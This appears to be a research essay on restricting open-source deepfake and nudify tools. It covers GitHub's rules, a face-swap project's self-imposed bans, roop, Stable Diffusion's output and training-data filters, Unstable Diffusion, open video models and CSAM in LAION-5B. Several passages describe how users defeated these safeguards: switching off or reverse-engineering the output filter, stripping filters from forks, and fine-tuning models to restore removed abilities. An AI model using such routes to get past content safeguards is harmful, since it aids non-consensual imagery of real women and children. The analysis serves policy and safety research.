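Deepfake code was still easy to find on GitHub in 2025. Ding and Suresh searched the site for "deepfake" and got about 7,200 repositories. They write that a majority were for sexual material, but their source is a 2023 NCOSE letter that predates the new rule. The search also finds programs that detect deepfakes, so we can't tell from the count whether the rule reduced the supply of abusive tools. Ding and Suresh also write that when a host takes down one deepfake repository, new ones can appear just as quickly. Copies of DeepNude were online four years after GitHub's first removals, which supports this claim, though nobody seems to have measured how many people used the replacements.

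GitHub also restricted people who had nothing to do with deepfakes. In September 2025, Indicator (2025), a publication about digital deception, reported that at least half a dozen repositories or whole accounts had recently disappeared from public view. They held resources for open-source intelligence, or investigation using publicly available information. One belonged to Roelof Temmingh, the creator of a well-known investigation program, who was adding links to a list of research tools when the page vanished. Temmingh and two others told Indicator that GitHub had given them no warning, whereas DeepFaceLab's developer had received three days' notice and an offer of more time. Cases like these make it easier for developers to believe that a narrow rule will later be applied more widely.

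By 2026 people who wanted fake nudes had less need of GitHub, because commercial undressing apps didn't require them to install code and general image models had improved. In May, Minnesota banned anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture with it. Ding and colleagues interpret the law as aimed mainly at undressing apps and not covering the models those apps use.

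A European watchdog reported on those models in July. It tested nine of the top image tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3% of tools had any moderation. A rule like GitHub's would probably miss most of them, unless their developers had advertised them for undressing people. Hugging Face's rules had been broader than GitHub's since 2023, but they had not kept these tools off the site. Gorwa and Veale reproduce a version that restricts sexual content "used or created" without the consent of the people shown, which covers actual misuse as well as the developer's intentions.

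## A face-swap project that set its own rules

Developers can restrict their own tools without waiting for a host to do it. Widder, Nafus and colleagues, in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), interviewed members of a face-swap project that had partly done so. Its leaders condemned non-consensual use, banned sexual content from their channels and refused to help people who made it. But they would not build a restriction into the program, because they expected someone to remove it.

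### The project and the interviews

Widder and colleagues do not name the project. Its first leader copied the face-swap code that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit and put it on GitHub, and later leaders rewrote it. In a statement on the GitHub page, the leaders favoured artistic, political and educational uses and refused to support illegal, unethical or non-consensual ones. For people who needed help, the page linked to a Discord server and a message board, where more than 500 users were often online at once. Anyone who even discussed sexual material there faced an immediate ban. The project took donations but had no company behind it.

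The leaders helped write the recruitment notice, and one of them posted it on the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, most of them about an hour long. They included developers, testers, moderators, hobbyists and professional video makers. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe. They had a median of seven years of programming experience and two years with the project. The researchers also watched discussions on the chat server and GitHub.

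Widder and colleagues picked this project because it had taken a public stand, so it was probably more scrupulous than most. Someone who used the program to make sexual videos of a colleague was unlikely to volunteer for an interview, and members may have been less frank because their leaders had approved the study. The researchers warn that interviews are a limited guide to what people do, and they had no count of the people who used the program for abuse.

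### Refusing to help

Several leaders thought withholding technical help was the best control they had. They banned people who asked for help with sexual deepfakes, often after discussing the case in private. One leader had no objection to pornography itself but supported a blanket ban, because a moderator can't tell from a chat message whether the person in the video is the user's willing wife or a neighbour's 12-year-old daughter.

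This kind of refusal could matter a good deal, because earlier research cited by Ding and colleagues describes deepfake help communities as an "entry point" where newcomers learn from experienced users. But someone the project turned away could still ask for help on MrDeepFakes. Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts "are having clear effects", but their evidence is that users praised the developers for doing all they could. This praise shows that the rules were popular among the people interviewed, but not that anyone made fewer abusive videos.

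The rules also had gaps. One leader sometimes learned about pornographic uses from crash logs, the reports developers receive when a program fails. The leader tried not to read those details, because the logs were useful for fixing bugs. Another interviewee thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without consent as long as nobody else saw it.

Outside pressure helped produce the rules. Google had dropped the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. GitHub required a code of conduct before it would remove the login page, and the leader also worked with GitHub to remove pornographic images from old discussion threads. So companies the project depended on got it to change its behaviour without deleting it. The leaders felt singled out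 because a rival project linked to a pornography site for technical support and apparently faced no such restrictions.

Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, call the faceswap project's promise of "zero tolerance" for unethical uses "responsibility washing". Ding and Suresh likewise point out that faceswap's policy comes with no technical barrier to making non-consensual intimate imagery. The charge would be too harsh for the project that Widder and colleagues studied, since its leaders did ban people and clean up their pages. It is harder to excuse the leader who had evidence of misuse from crash logs and preferred to improve the software.

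### Freedom 0 and the licence

Free-software developers call the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". According to David Gray Widder's Stack Overflow article *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, the Free Software Foundation opposes even licences that forbid using a program for torture. The foundation argues that nobody could enforce such a term, and that many different ethical conditions would push people towards proprietary software.

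The face-swap project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone copy, change and share a program but requires people who publish a changed version to do so on the same terms. A contributor summed up the project's position as "There is no reversal." Widder and colleagues largely agree, because changing the licence would require permission from many past contributors, some of them anonymous. They add that one of the leaders who complained about having no control had helped choose the licence.

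Robinson and colleagues therefore see the first choice of licence as the moment when developers have the most influence. But *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) argues that views about acceptable uses of AI change, so contributors can hardly know in advance everything they will want to forbid. That is a fair excuse for someone who releases a general image model, but a weak one for a face-swap project whose code came from a Reddit forum full of non-consensual pornography.

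The GPL allowed the leaders to add a filter, but it also allowed other people to remove it. The leaders had discussed software that would recognise and block pornographic content, as well as watermarks that would identify a video as fake. Some members objected on principle, and one said that forcing restrictions on people would mean "actively" invading their systems. The more common objection was that a filter would be pointless.

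### "Just a tool"

Some interviewees compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting, or to Photoshop. On this view, a tool is neutral and only its user can do wrong.

The comparison with paint is imperfect because most paintings aren't offensive, whereas Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 count in which 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. The count covers only videos that people had posted, and it doesn't measure this project's share. Still, developers who knew of it could predict a common harmful use of their work, which a paint manufacturer can't do. Designers also make some uses easier than others, even when they leave the final choice to the user. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 4*, a podcast interview, Widder gives the example of a gun, which can be thrown like a frisbee but makes a poor one.

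Several interviewees said that realistic deepfakes took so much effort that people with bad intentions would rarely bother. By that reasoning, a filter that adds effort should also deter some of them. Meanwhile, the leaders were working to make the program easier to use and its results more realistic, which would reduce the effort that these interviewees were counting on as a safeguard.

Others argued that spreading deepfakes would protect people, since viewers who had seen many fakes would stop trusting video. That distrust might help against political hoaxes, but it does much less for a woman in a sexual deepfake, who can be humiliated by a video that everyone knows is false. Ding and Suresh cite a survey in which people considered pornographic deepfakes no less wrong when they were labelled as fictional.

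### Would users follow a fork?

One leader argued, more practically, that if the project added a filter, somebody would copy the code, remove the filter and publish a fork. Everyone would then switch to the fork, which would have no ethical guidelines or moderators. The project would have driven people away from the only place that discouraged abuse.

This would happen only if someone maintained an unfiltered fork and many users moved to it, including some whom the original project had been restraining.

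People who make sexual deepfakes would have an obvious reason to move to a fork. But one leader admitted that they would not tell the moderators what they were doing, so the project already had little control over them, and losing them would matter little. Losing people who make parodies or film effects, or beginners who mainly want to learn about AI, would be more serious. Robinson and colleagues cite research suggesting that there are many such beginners, and a moderated project gives them an alternative to learning on MrDeepFakes. These users would have no reason to leave unless the filter slowed the program down or blocked innocent videos. The argument therefore depends heavily on how good the filter is, which the leaders could have tested.

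The leader's argument about maintenance was stronger. A fork that only removes the filter takes little work to maintain, because its owner can copy each improvement from the original project. Maintenance becomes much harder if the original project shuts down, or if the filter is built so deeply into the program that every update breaks the fork.

One interviewee thought a filter would be worthwhile anyway. He said people who want to make abusive pornography mostly want the result, so a restriction would stop many of them, though it wouldn't stop very good programmers. On the Open Source Initiative podcast, Widder calls such a restriction a speed bump and argues that preventing even 10% of harmful uses, an illustrative figure, would make a real difference to the women affected.

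One person's work can spread more easily than this reply suggests. Only one programmer has to remove the filter, and everyone else can download the result. Most people then only have to find the fork and trust the stranger who made it. That trust can be misplaced. Some cracked copies of DeepNude contained malware, and an interviewee recalled a closed face-swap app whose maker had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. But finding a fork and trusting its maker is still much easier than learning to program, and it gets easier as the fork becomes well known.

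If a filter would send people to an unmoderated fork, refusing to help them would also send them elsewhere, and MrDeepFakes already existed. The leaders refused anyway. One member treated this as a choice about his own labour, saying he didn't have to teach anybody to put an actress's face into pornography. That is a good reason to refuse help even if the person gets it elsewhere, and an equally good reason not to hand out a program that does nothing to prevent such videos.

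### Roop and its descendants

Roop, a later face-swap program, appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and needed only one picture of a face, with no training. The *Roop* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project under the GPL and reproduces a statement in which the developers say they had taken measures to prevent inappropriate content such as nudity. This suggests that developers could put a restriction into a GPL program, whether or not it would last.

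Roop's maintainer then gave up the project. In a notice on GitHub's *Roop* page, the maintainer blamed a developer with write access who had added a "problematic video" to the documentation in July or August 2023, while the maintainer was on a break. Nobody mentioned it for two weeks. The maintainer called it a complete breach of trust and no longer wanted to oversee software "with such ethical issues". In another version of the notice, the maintainer cited only a lack of interest and time.

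A roop maintainer did what many of Widder's interviewees thought useless, and the effect was limited. The official version stopped receiving updates, but people could still download and run it. By May 2025 roop had 29,760 stars and 6,742 forks on GitHub. Most GitHub forks are personal copies that nobody develops, but at least one of roop's became a separate project. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,416 stars for that fork in December 2024, about 8% of roop's May 2025 total.

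The star comparison is only weak evidence against the claim that everyone moves to a fork. Stars don't measure use, and people rarely remove them, so roop's total includes many people who had stopped using it. The comparison also misses successors that started as new repositories, and this fork's owner may have started it for reasons other than the restrictions. A proper test would follow the same users before and after a project added a filter, but no one seems to have done that.

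Other developers added filters under pressure from GitHub. One face-swap extension for image generators, partly based on roop, returned with a nudity detector after GitHub blocked an earlier version. Its changelog, as copied on ComfyDeploy, lists an "NSFW-detector to not violate GitHub rules" (NSFW means "not safe for work"). Another face-swap extension's page describes a "reboot" with enforced protection against NSFW content but doesn't give a reason.

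The first extension's maintainer also offers a separate roop-based program, advertised on its GitHub page as having no forced filter, so the maintainer had not turned against unfiltered tools. In 2025 another user submitted a change to remove the extension's detector. Ecosyste.ms lists the request as closed, which can mean it was either accepted or refused.

These cases support the first half of the fork argument, that someone will produce an unfiltered version. Here it was a developer who had filtered another tool. The second half, that the filter leaves things worse than before, is still unproven. People who installed the filtered extension and never looked further had a tool less suited to abuse, and GitHub's rule was enough to bring that about.

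### "Someone else would build it"

Interviewees also argued that stopping work would achieve nothing because deepfake technology would advance without them. Discussing the program's likely use in an attempt to influence an election, one leader said that the people responsible would otherwise have used another app. Others said that it was too late to contain the technology, or that bans only lead people to continue in secret. One recalled that when GitHub took down youtube-dl, a video-downloading program, copies of it spread.

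Suppose ten groups can each write an equally good face-swap program. If one group stops, users switch to another group's program and the amount of abuse stays the same, but if all ten stop, there is no program to switch to. Each group can therefore truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing, even though these programs exist only because of the ten groups together. Every group that carries on for this reason also gives the others the same excuse, which helps make the belief true.

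Real projects are not interchangeable in this way. One professional video maker doubted that any other open-source program could match a rival project's software. A leader of the project in the study wanted to make an "impenetrable" field of computer science as accessible as possible. If he succeeded, more people could make deepfakes than if he had stopped, so he can't take credit for widening access and also maintain that his work made no difference.

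Some members conceded that stopping would cause a delay but dismissed it as ineffective. Widder disagrees on the podcast, saying that many open-source projects are short of labour and that withdrawing it can slow them down. A delay has some value for people who would otherwise become targets in the meantime, but its length depends on who leaves. Losing a volunteer who fixes the program's menus delays the project very little, while losing the only person who understands its central algorithm might delay it a lot.

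The interviewees were right that the technology would spread. Their restraint would not have prevented roop, or the general image models that companies released from 2022. Preventing those would have required volunteers, companies and governments to cooperate, and they had no common organisation. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also cite the philosopher Daniel Chandler's view that societies can abandon even large technological systems if they have the political will.

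Robinson and colleagues try to explain what an individual owes in such a situation. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who separated blame for a past wrong from responsibility for changing the conditions that produce it. In her view, everyone who takes part in those conditions shares this responsibility, and how much they bear depends on their power, how far they benefit, how strong an interest they have in change and how well they can organise with others. A developer who says "someone else would build it" may have an answer to the charge of having caused a particular deepfake, but on Young's account still shares responsibility for the conditions and ought to organise with those other developers to change them.

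Their example is Project Maven, a contract under which Google supplied AI to the American military for analysing drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, some refused to build a security feature the work required, and Google let the contract lapse. The example shows that collective refusal can work. But Google's staff had one employer, which could end the contract with one decision, while face-swap developers were scattered, often anonymous and free to start again under another name. And Widder says on the podcast that he believes the military project later resumed in some form.

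Robinson and colleagues apply a theory to other people's research on deepfakes and offer no new evidence from developers, so they don't show how face-swap developers could organise. One study they cite found that programmers usually referred to the people in deepfakes as a "face" or "data" and rarely discussed the effect on them. Developers who talk this way are unlikely to start a joint refusal by themselves.

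### What Widder and colleagues propose

Widder and colleagues make six proposals they call tentative, three of them for projects. They suggest that project leaders say which uses they oppose and ban people who pursue them, teach users what abuse does to its victims, and consider technical restrictions while researchers study how long these last. The teaching proposal is based on research in other settings, where increasing men's empathy for victims had some effect. Teaching might influence a careless beginner, but it seems less likely to dissuade a buyer who wants to humiliate someone.

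A code host could show how people use a program, so that abuse would affect its developers' reputations. The interviews support this idea. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if someone misused the software, but it would bother him if a misuse went viral with the project's name attached. Platforms should also publish rules on downstream use and apply them consistently. GitHub adopted such a rule in 2024, but its earlier treatment of the project suggests that applying rules consistently is harder than publishing them.

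The last proposal is to publicise and study "ethical source" licences, which forbid certain uses. One of them, the Hippocratic License, bars any use that violates human rights laws. In his Stack Overflow article, Widder accepts that anonymous users might go on making non-consensual pornography regardless of the licence. But Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the ethical source movement, told him that company lawyers care very much about licence terms. Such a licence would therefore have more effect on businesses that want to stay within the law than on the people the face-swap project was banning from its chat server.

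## Stable Diffusion's content filters and what users did about them

The leaders of the face-swap project predicted that users would strip out any filter, but they never tried one. Stability AI tried one, on a much larger scale than the face-swap project, when it released Stable Diffusion with an output filter in August 2022. Three months later, for version 2.0, it filtered the training data instead. Both releases came from the same company and reached much the same users, so they allow an unusually direct comparison of the two safeguards.

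### The output filter of August 2022

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced that the software included a safety classifier by default. The classifier was meant to remove "outputs that may not be desired by the model user", and the company said the settings were easy to adjust. Such a filter spares users from seeing unwanted images, but it does little to protect a woman from a user who is trying to make a fake nude of her.

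The filter checked each image after the model had finished it. It used CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar lists. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), a paper on safety checkers, the filter used cosine similarity to compare each image's list with 17 stored lists, each representing a sensitive concept. It blocked an image if its similarity to any concept exceeded the threshold that the developers had set by hand for that concept.

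The developers published the 17 lists of numbers but not the words they represented. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert explained that the developers had hidden the words to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it anyway and found, in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence. They objected that the secrecy made it hard for people to improve the filter or prevent misuse in their own applications.

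But users could have removed even a perfect filter, because it was a separate component on their own computers. It checked each picture only after the model had generated it, and removing it did not change what the model could generate. Kamachee and colleagues describe switching it off as trivial. Some people never had the filter. ActuIA reports that the model leaked before its public release and that people on 4chan used it to make nude images.

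Other people wanted a filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, one developer asked how to restore the output filter, which seemed to be off by default in version 2.0. The developer ran a Twitter bot that posted generated pictures and felt that a public bot needed the check. The filter could therefore help people who wanted to prevent accidents, but it could not restrain anyone else.

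The release also came with a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model. They also found no report that the company's testers had checked before release how easily people could use the model to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

### Filtering the training data

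According to Boykis (2022), the developers trained the first Stable Diffusion on 2.3 billion images. They selected these from LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, using a score for how attractive each image looked. LAION included a good deal of pornography and, as a later investigation found, some images of child abuse.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained the change in version 2.0 to users on Discord. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." An image model can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so one that has learned to draw both children and pornography may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The operator of a hosted service can try to block such requests, but the developer of an open model has to leave out one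 of the two before release, and Mostaque left out the pornography. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* later committed the company to keeping images of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data.

To find the pornography, the company used a classifier from LAION that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1. The developers therefore threw out even pictures with fairly low scores, which removed most pornography but also many innocent pictures of people.

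Stability AI soon admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, released with that post, the developers raised the threshold to 0.98, so a picture with a score of 0.9 now stayed in the dataset. The company said the new setting still removed adult content while making fewer mistakes, which would be true if the classifier gave most pornography a score very close to 1.

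The developers made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further on the looser selection of images. The standard-resolution model had already gone through 1.4 million training steps, and they added 220,000, so about six-sevenths of its training took place under the strict filter.

### The reaction to version 2.0

Users accused Stability AI of censorship and restricting artistic freedom. Mostaque replied that anyone could fine-tune the model on sexual images, and that no critic had given a good reason for putting both children and pornography into an open model. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that the community could top as it liked. He also said it was much easier to add something to a model than to remove it.

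Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at drawing celebrities and no longer imitated popular artists on request. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, thought it reasonable to assume that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. Mostaque attributed the change to a new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's words. The previous encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, had learned the names of many artists and celebrities from data that OpenAI kept private. Its replacement, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION's public data, which contained far fewer of those names. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* points out that developers could now find out what data the encoder was trained on, but this did little for users whose favourite prompts had stopped working.

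Creative Bloq quoted one user who doubted that the new model could match the old ones after losing so many good pictures. Another expected the community to restore what the company had removed, and told people not to worry because they would soon be able to make nude pictures of celebrities again.

The community mostly didn't bother. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and counted the variants of each Stable Diffusion version that were tagged for sexual content. They also searched for sexual images made with each version.

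| Version | Released | Sexual variants | Sexual variants for each non-sexual one | Sexual images found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August to October 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | at least 179,345 |
| 2.x | from November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
| XL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | at least 300,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues present this as a success for training-data filtering, though they allow that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. Their ratios of sexual to non-sexual variants make it possible to separate the drop in sexual use from the drop in overall use. Dividing the number of sexual variants by these ratios gives roughly 76,000 non-sexual variants for version 1 and only about 930 for version 2, so people avoided version 2 for nearly everything, including landscapes and cartoons. If those who did use it had made sexual variants in the same proportion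 as users of version 1, they would have made about 460 instead of 186. This drop of about 60% is substantial but far smaller than the raw fall from 37,075 to 186.

The rest of the fall came from the model's general unpopularity, which the filter partly caused. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content. The shortage of people in the training data also made it worse at ordinary portraits. But the counts include version 2.1, whose much looser filter did not win users back, so the new text encoder and a bad first impression probably mattered too.

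Users could reject version 2.0 because they still had version 1.5. Stability AI could not withdraw the older version, so the company had to compete with it.

In July 2023, eight months after version 2.0, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL. Kamachee and colleagues believe that the company had resumed training on sexual images after the backlash. The technical report gives no details about such images, so they infer this from how people used the model. If they are right, users regained the ability to generate sexual images without having to rebuild it themselves.

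### Unstable Diffusion

One group, Unstable Diffusion, did set out to make its own model. It was a Discord community that formed soon after Stable Diffusion's release to make sexual images without restrictions. According to PromptLayer, it was collecting about $2,500 a month on the membership site Patreon by November 2022. When version 2.0 came out, the group announced that it would break away from Stability AI's models. One of its moderators argued that nothing stops artists from drawing whatever they like with a brush, much as members of the face-swap project had compared their program to paint.

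In December the group opened a campaign on Kickstarter, where backers pledge money and pay only if a project reaches its target. GAMINGbible's *AI generated porn project banned from Kickstarter* quotes the group's claim that $25,000 would pay for training on 75 million images. About a third would be anime and cosplay, a third art from portfolio sites such as ArtStation and DeviantArt, and a third photographs. The campaign page mentioned better human anatomy and art for everyone. CBR reported that 867 backers had pledged $56,177.

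Kickstarter then suspended the campaign. *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, a post by darjr on a role-playing game forum, contains the notice sent to backers. In it, Kickstarter said that it suspends projects only on strong evidence that they misrepresent themselves or otherwise break the letter or spirit of its rules, but it named no particular rule. Kotaku reproduced a general statement on AI projects in which Kickstarter said that it sometimes looks past a project's stated purpose to the intention behind it, and mentioned its ban on promoting bigotry towards marginalised groups. Insider's *An AI porn lobby group had its fundraising campaign booted off Kickstarter* reports that a Kickstarter representative declined to discuss the decision.

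The pressure on Kickstarter seems to have come largely from artists. 80 Level reported that critics feared for artists' careers and also warned that people would use the tool to make non-consensual pornography. The group's chief executive, Arman Chaudhry, blamed "a loud subset of artists". Illustrators had a grievance because the group planned to train on about 25 million pictures from the sites where they showed their work. They were also organised and easy for journalists to find, unlike most women who appear in deepfakes. Kickstarter may well have acted mainly because of the dispute about copying, with non-consensual pornography as a secondary concern.

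The group received none of the money because of the suspension. Kotaku wrote that backers got refunds, but Kickstarter told Insider that it had never charged them, because it cancelled the project before the campaign ended.

The group raised money outside Kickstarter. Plisio's *Unstable Diffusion AI* puts its direct donations in 2023 at about $26,000 and its Patreon income in April 2026 at about $1,998 a month, from 149 people. PromptLayer gives the same figure for the donations. Both sources are company blogs, and one may have copied the other. If the figure is right, the donations slightly exceeded the $25,000 the group had asked for but were less than half of what Kickstarter's users had pledged.

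It is unclear whether the group ever trained a model on the 75 million images. By 2026 it was selling credits for a hosted image generator that, according to Plisio, works the same way as Stable Diffusion. A host or a payment company could cut off this service much more easily than the open model described in the Kickstarter campaign.

### What a new model costs

Unstable Diffusion's target of $25,000 was a plausible budget for adapting a model but far too small for building one. According to the model card on Hugging Face, training the first Stable Diffusion took an estimated 200,000 processor-hours on A100s, a powerful kind of processor. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost $400,000, before any salaries or failed attempts. The $25,000 would cover about 6% of that.

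The amount of data differs even more. Each training step for version 2.0 used 2,048 images, so the standard-resolution model processed about 2.9 billion images over its 1.4 million steps, counting repeats. A user needs only a handful of images to add one person's face. Microsoft offers customers a method called DreamBooth that fine-tunes version 2.1 on five to ten pictures of a subject. DreamBooth came out in September 2022, a month after the first Stable Diffusion.

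Fine-tuning takes this little effort because the base model has already learned what faces, bodies and lighting look like, so the user only has to supply the details of one person's appearance. Restoring a broad ability that a developer has filtered out is harder, because the model has not learned the general knowledge either. Unstable Diffusion planned to use 75 million images, which suggests how much data its members thought they would need to do this thoroughly.

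Communities have therefore concentrated on cheap additions. Civitai reported that people used its site to train 446,000 LoRA add-on files in 2024, or about 1,200 a day. Some projects are larger, such as PurpleSmart.AI's Pony models, which specialise in drawn characters rather than realistic people. Independent developers rarely publish their budgets, so the Kickstarter plan provides one of the few figures available. The best-known additions all depend on a base model, and companies paid for nearly all the base models that people have adapted for realistic sexual images. A new company model can quickly change what hobbyists can make, as happened in 2024 when Flux appeared and the number of downloadable deepfake models rose.

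### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generation reached the same turning point in 2025 that image generation reached in 2022. To see which models people were adapting for sexual content, they chose ten families of open-weight video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month. They searched for the models' names on six Reddit forums, three of them pornographic, as well as on Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models.

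For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the non-sexual results. A ratio above 1 means the family makes up a larger share of the sexual results than of the non-sexual ones. They single out four families.

| Model family | Reddit results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
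| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

The evidence is strongest for Wan, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wan is above 1 on all three measures and accounted for 62% of the sexual models and 94% of the sexual videos. But it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai, so people there seem to choose it because it is the best open video model for most purposes. Stable Video Diffusion, from Stability AI, stands out only on Reddit. The case against HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video is weaker because each is above 1 on one measure and well below 1 on the other two.

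These are also counts of search results, which are a poor measure of how many people use a model. A search for a short name such as "Wan" or "Cosmos" could pick up unrelated posts. More importantly, the researchers did not look for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons. They assumed that a model's use for pornography in general indicates its use for NCII. This assumption is reasonable as a rough guide, because both need realistic bodies, but much of the pornography may show invented people.

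The researchers also read the ten developers' technical reports and licences and wrote to all ten. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said they had filtered sexual images from the training data and tested for sexual content, but didn't explain how. Among the reports, only Wan's mentioned such filtering, in one sentence. None described testing what the model could do after someone had fine-tuned it, although fine-tuned variants cause much of the harm. None mentioned a staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a hosted service and watches how people misuse it. Five of the ten developers prohibited NCII in their licences, which takes almost no effort.

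Alibaba reported filtering all of Wan's training data by a score for sexual content, yet Wan became the leading open model for sexual video. Version 2.0 is therefore not proof that filtering works. Wan's filter may have been loose, or fine-tuning may have restored what it removed. Outsiders can't tell which without a published threshold, because "filtering" can describe very different policies. Stability AI used the word for thresholds of both 0.1 and 0.98.

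For comparison, the researchers searched Reddit for Grok Imagine, a hosted video generator that xAI deliberately allowed to make sexual content. Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results, but its ratio was only 0.58.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, reported that the number of realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figure was probably tiny, and the percentage doesn't show which models people used. But the rise came in the same period as the new video models, which may have contributed to it.

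### Stability AI's rules since 2025

On 31 July 2025 Stability AI introduced new terms that apply to people who run its models on their own machines as well as to customers of its hosted services (*Acceptable Use Policy*, 2025). According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the terms prohibit all sexually explicit content, with or without consent. Civitai wrote that it had looked for a less disruptive solution until the deadline. It then withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image generator.

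The rule had an immediate effect on Civitai because it is a company with a public address and something to lose in court. Someone with a copy of version 1.5 on a home computer could ignore the rule. It is doubtful whether the new terms apply to such copies, since version 1.5 was released in 2022 under a different licence.

By November 2026, Stability AI had divided its safeguards according to what it could control. In *Stable Safety*, the company promises filters on prompts and finished images only for its hosted services. For models that people download, it relies mainly on filtering the training data, and it promises this only for versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". That would exclude the first Stable Diffusion, a joint project with the company Runway and a Munich university. In its transparency report, Stability AI says it has checked part of its current training data against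 lists of known CSAM and found none.

Other developers have not followed consistently, as the European watchdog's test of image tools on Hugging Face showed in July 2026. Some of the tools that failed may be variants that other people fine-tuned, but a person who wants a fake nude can download a variant as easily as an original.

### Do users get around every limit?

The output filter gives reason for pessimism about content filters, because from the first day it stopped only people who chose not to bypass it. Enough fine-tuning can, in principle, also undo training-data filtering.

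Users' response to version 2.0 fits that account less well. They had the weights, the fine-tuning tools and a founder who told them to go ahead, but they made only 186 sexual variants. Nearly everyone who wanted such images used version 1.5 and later moved to newer models without the limit. The limit mostly held, but it prevented little harm because people could make such images with other models with less effort. The "rival" here was Stability AI itself, which had released an unfiltered model three months earlier and apparently released another the following summer.

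If that is the right explanation, decisions by a few companies matter more than the determination of thousands of hobbyists. Filtering training data achieves little while an equally good unfiltered model is available. It achieves more as the filtered model improves relative to the unfiltered ones, because users then have to choose between better pictures and fewer restrictions. By the same reasoning, the company that first releases an unfiltered model at a new level of quality does the most damage. Kamachee and colleagues warn that such early releases shape what users expect and what other developers build on.

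Kamachee and colleagues answer the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument mainly with a comparison to online piracy. Removing links to pirated films and music from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined people could still find the files. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative and needs to succeed only once. Still, many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill, and some of them would probably give up if the easiest tool didn't work.

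Developers may also be able to make retraining harder. Kamachee and colleagues describe an experimental method that suppresses a model's ability to make sexual images. It withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on such images, and the model could still learn harmless subjects. That might stop a hobbyist who wants a quick result, but a group with money could train for longer. Stability AI used 220,000 steps to turn Stable Diffusion 2.0 into version 2.1.

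Nobody has yet seen how a community responds when every good open model has the limit. If version 1.5 had not been available, some users would surely have put more work into retraining version 2.0, and everyone else could have downloaded a single good result. Unstable Diffusion's supporters pledged $56,177 within a few weeks even though version 1.5 was free, which suggests that money would have been available for retraining, but it would not have paid for a new base model.

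## Child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version eight months later. A year before the report, users had fought Stability AI over the pornography missing from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but the demand to remove CSAM was much harder to argue with. Open developers complied more fully than they had over face swaps or adult pornography, though anonymous offenders went on making synthetic CSAM.

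### How the researchers checked the links

The dataset has more than 5.85 billion entries taken from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, according to LAION (2023). The entries contain links to pictures, not the pictures themselves, so a developer has to download the pictures to train a model. Anyone who downloaded the pictures for the full dataset also downloaded whatever linked abuse images were still online.

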